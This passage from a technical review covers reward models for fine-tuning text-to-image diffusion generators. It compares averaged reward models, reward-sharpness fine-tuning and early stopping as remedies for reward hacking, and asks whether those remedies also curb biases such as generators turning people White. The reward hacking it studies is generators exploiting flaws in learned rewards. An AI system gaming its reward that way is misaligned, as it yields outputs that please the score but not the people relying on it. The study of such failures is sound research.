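He et al. object that comparing every pair of images takes too much computation. A group of 24 images requires 276 comparisons, but only 24 evaluations if each image is scored separately. Pairwise comparison also needs a model that can compare images, so it doesn't suit rewards such as text accuracy.

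### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their outputs should cancel some of the errors. Yuan and colleagues tested this on inpainting, using nine reward models. Each model ranked 16 candidate images per prompt, and the images with the best and worst average ranks became a preference pair for training. Ranks can be averaged even though the models score on different scales.

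In a first comparison, with the same training settings for every reward model, training with the average gave results that GPT-4 rated close to those of the best single model. On the main benchmark, its results were rated 82.2 with BrushNet, just below PickScore's, and 84.6 with FLUX.1 Fill, just below HPSv2's. After tuning the settings, the team compared the average with PickScore and HPSv2 on different amounts of data and reports that the average gave the best results. Averaging therefore looks like a safe choice, especially for a developer who doesn't know which reward model will suit a generator.

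The average also produced brightness, composition and colour ratings between those for HPSv2 and PickScore, as we should expect. Suppose each reward model's error has a part that all nine share and a part of its own. If the separate parts are independent and similar in size, averaging the nine models reduces that part of the error to about a third of its typical size but leaves the shared part unchanged.

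Yuan and colleagues later concluded that training on the average still led to reward hacking. The other reward models tended to score the resulting images higher than those from another way of combining rewards, while GPT-4 scored them lower. A calibrated version, which trains the generator to match the size of the gap in average rank, raised GPT-4's rating from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill. These runs used better training settings than the first comparison, and the BrushNet gain is smaller than the variation between repeated ratings. Leaving out VQAScore, the weakest of the nine reward models, gave similar ratings of 83.7 and 89.0. The calibrated version also amplified the reward models' shared biases, so the team had to give more weight to CLIP and another model to offset them.

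In this study, the nine models scored each candidate only once, before training began. In methods that generate new images throughout training, all nine would have to score every batch.

### Smoother rewards and early stopping

Training that follows a reward model's gradient can exploit tiny changes that raise the score sharply. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to prevent this by having the generator follow the gradient of a flattened reward, whose score changes less when the image or network weights change slightly. Combining both kinds of flattening reduced reward hacking the most. The remedy is meant for methods that use the gradient, such as DRaFT and ReFL, and is less useful for methods that use only the score.

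Early stopping works with any method. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, neither combining several rewards nor adding a KL penalty removed hacking, so they still recommend early stopping as a safeguard. It is hard to know when to stop, because the learned reward keeps rising. Ban and colleagues had a VLM compare images for 1,000 prompts at five checkpoints, in both orders, for a total of 10,000 judgements per run. This takes little compute compared with training. But stopping early can't make up for a bad reward. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on preference alone, even the best checkpoint was only about as good as the original generator.

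### Do remedies for hacking also reduce bias?

Several of these remedies check rewards against something else, such as other reward models or the untrained generator, so a bias that most reward models share won't stand out. In the noise optimisation tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, optimising for either HPSv2 or ImageReward turned most non-White people White. When He and colleagues used GARDO to train FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, ImageReward was one of the two models they used to identify suspicious images. If making a person White raises both scores, GARDO is unlikely to penalise the change.

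The remedies for bias instead change what the reward model learns, such as by rebalancing preference data for gender, or how developers use its score, such as by subtracting attractiveness from it. CrossPairs, which teach a reward model to check an image's content, correct a blind spot and also kept a generator from getting worse at following prompts during training. This is the clearest case of one remedy helping with two kinds of error, but it doesn't concern how people look.

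Remedies for bias and for hacking could also work against each other. Suppose a generator draws 90% men, and a developer uses rebalanced data to train a reward model that favours women. A KL penalty would hold the generator close to its old balance. GARDO might hinder the correction more, because it treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of possible hacking, and images of women would score well on the new model but less well on any uncorrected model that scores men higher.

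Yuan and colleagues come closest to testing bias and reward hacking together, but they measured only biases in brightness, composition and colour. They do not report how training changed the race, gender or attractiveness of the people in the images, and neither do Ban and colleagues, He and colleagues or *RewardDance*.

A veto might help with some of these biases. A VLM could compare each new image with one made by the generator before reward training, and cancel the preference reward if the person had less clothing without a reason in the prompt. This wouldn't work for racial balance, because a single picture of a White doctor isn't a fault. The imbalance appears only across many images, so a developer would have to measure the whole set and adjust the reward accordingly.
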